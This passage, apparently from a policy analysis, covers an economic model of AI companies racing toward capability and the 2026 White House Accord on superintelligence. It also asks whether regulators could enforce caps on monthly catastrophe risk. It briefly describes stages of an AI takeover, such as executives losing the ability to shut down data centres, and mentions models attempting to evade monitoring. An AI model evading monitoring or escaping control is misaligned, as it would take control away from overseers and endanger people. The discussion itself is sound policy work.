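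| Share of the gap due to the prize, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the prize, averaged over both orders | 65% | 44% |

Cooperation still removes most of the risk, but the prize accounts for less of the racing. The last two rows differ because the two causes of racing multiply each other. Removing either one greatly slows the companies, so whichever the modeller removes first appears to account for most of the racing. On the average measure, the companies' disregard for each other's losses becomes the larger cause at 25%.

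If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, companies race even without the prize. The danger is then so small that impatience and disregard for one another alone lead them to spend more than half of their computing power on capability research.

Gan describes Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* as a study of two firms that share a disaster hazard and choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. In their model, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, which agrees with Gan's finding that a lower hazard makes racing easier to explain. Cooperation is harder to sustain if the firms can hide how capable their systems are. In Gan's model, each firm sets one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot slow down on condition that a rival does the same. Gan's model may therefore be too pessimistic about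 voluntary restraint, at least when firms can observe each other.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed amount of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. Gan instead assumes that each new company has its own computing power. If each company's contribution to the hazard is also fixed, so that newcomers add to the total, individual companies may spend a smaller share on capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. Both papers therefore suggest that a merger could make the industry safer, although neither shows that this benefit would outweigh the usual harms of monopoly.

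### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

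Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its own speed. The quoted terms support this reading, since they cover controls and audits but do not limit computing power, the pace of development or the monthly risk. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that the accord is not legally enforceable, although its text reads "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

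Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed on a deadline of December 31, 2026 for forming the internal teams and hiring external auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees aim to hold their first reviews by the same day. None of these steps concerns how fast the signatories develop AI.

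Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that audits can improve safety research but never delay a release. Real audits might delay one. If an auditor reported that a company could not control its newest AI system, the board would find it harder to launch on time, and a rival that had received a similar report might also wait. The accord could slow development this way, but only if boards act on bad news even when that means losing their lead. The model gives good reasons to doubt that they would without a rule that also binds their competitors.

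The accord's auditors would also have a much easier task than the assessors that the AI Futures Project proposes. They would only have to check whether a company's controls work as intended, not estimate the probability of catastrophe, so their reports alone would not be enough to enforce a monthly cap.

### Whether anyone can assess a monthly hazard

All the numbers behind these policies are judgments or assumptions, not measurements. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% and 40% risks, the three companies and the one-year lead come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which the group stresses is uncertain. Gan added further assumptions, such as the size of the commercial prize. The 8% and the 69 months are calculated from such inputs, so any doubt about the inputs applies to them too.

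A regulator enforcing a legal cap would need a numerical estimate of the risk every month, but she could not check it against experience. By the standard confidence limit used earlier, ruling out a hazard of 1% a month would take about 300 months of operation without a catastrophe. Three companies would need more than eight years to accumulate that record, and by then their models would be very different from the ones they started with.

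Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgment, and the result would depend on how the regulator combined their opinions. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The company would break a 1% cap if the regulator used the average, 1.2%, but pass if it used the median, 0.5%. With the average, the company would only have to persuade the most worried assessor to say 2% instead of 3% to pass. The AI Futures Project expects companies to apply this kind of pressure and says that few institutions could resist it. It also warns that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on computing power.

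Assessors must also agree on what they are estimating. A takeover by AI would probably happen in steps. Assessors could date it from the moment a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or from the death of a billion people. The first event is much more likely than the second, so a company might exceed a risk cap under the first definition but comply under the second. The group prefers early thresholds because governments may be powerless by the time a late one is reached. It admits that the early thresholds are still vague.

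A cap on monthly risk would require a numerical estimate, and assessors have little practice at producing one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic and has published a risk report on several developers, but the report does not estimate the risk numerically.

Gan suggests that the most useful thing to measure is how much safety research lowers the hazard of catastrophe, since this determines whether a regulator can keep her promises and how much she must give up to keep them. But measuring that reduction requires some way of estimating the hazard. Researchers can measure how much a method reduces smaller failures, such as attempts to evade monitoring, but they then have to assume that catastrophes become rarer in the same proportion.

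Comparisons may be more reliable than absolute numbers. An assessor with full access might have good reasons to think that a new model is five times as dangerous as the last one without knowing whether the hazard has risen from 0.1% to 0.5% a month or from 1% to 5%. That would be enough to enforce a rule against deploying a model more dangerous than the company's current one, but not a cap of 1% a month, which the company would meet in the first case and break in the second.
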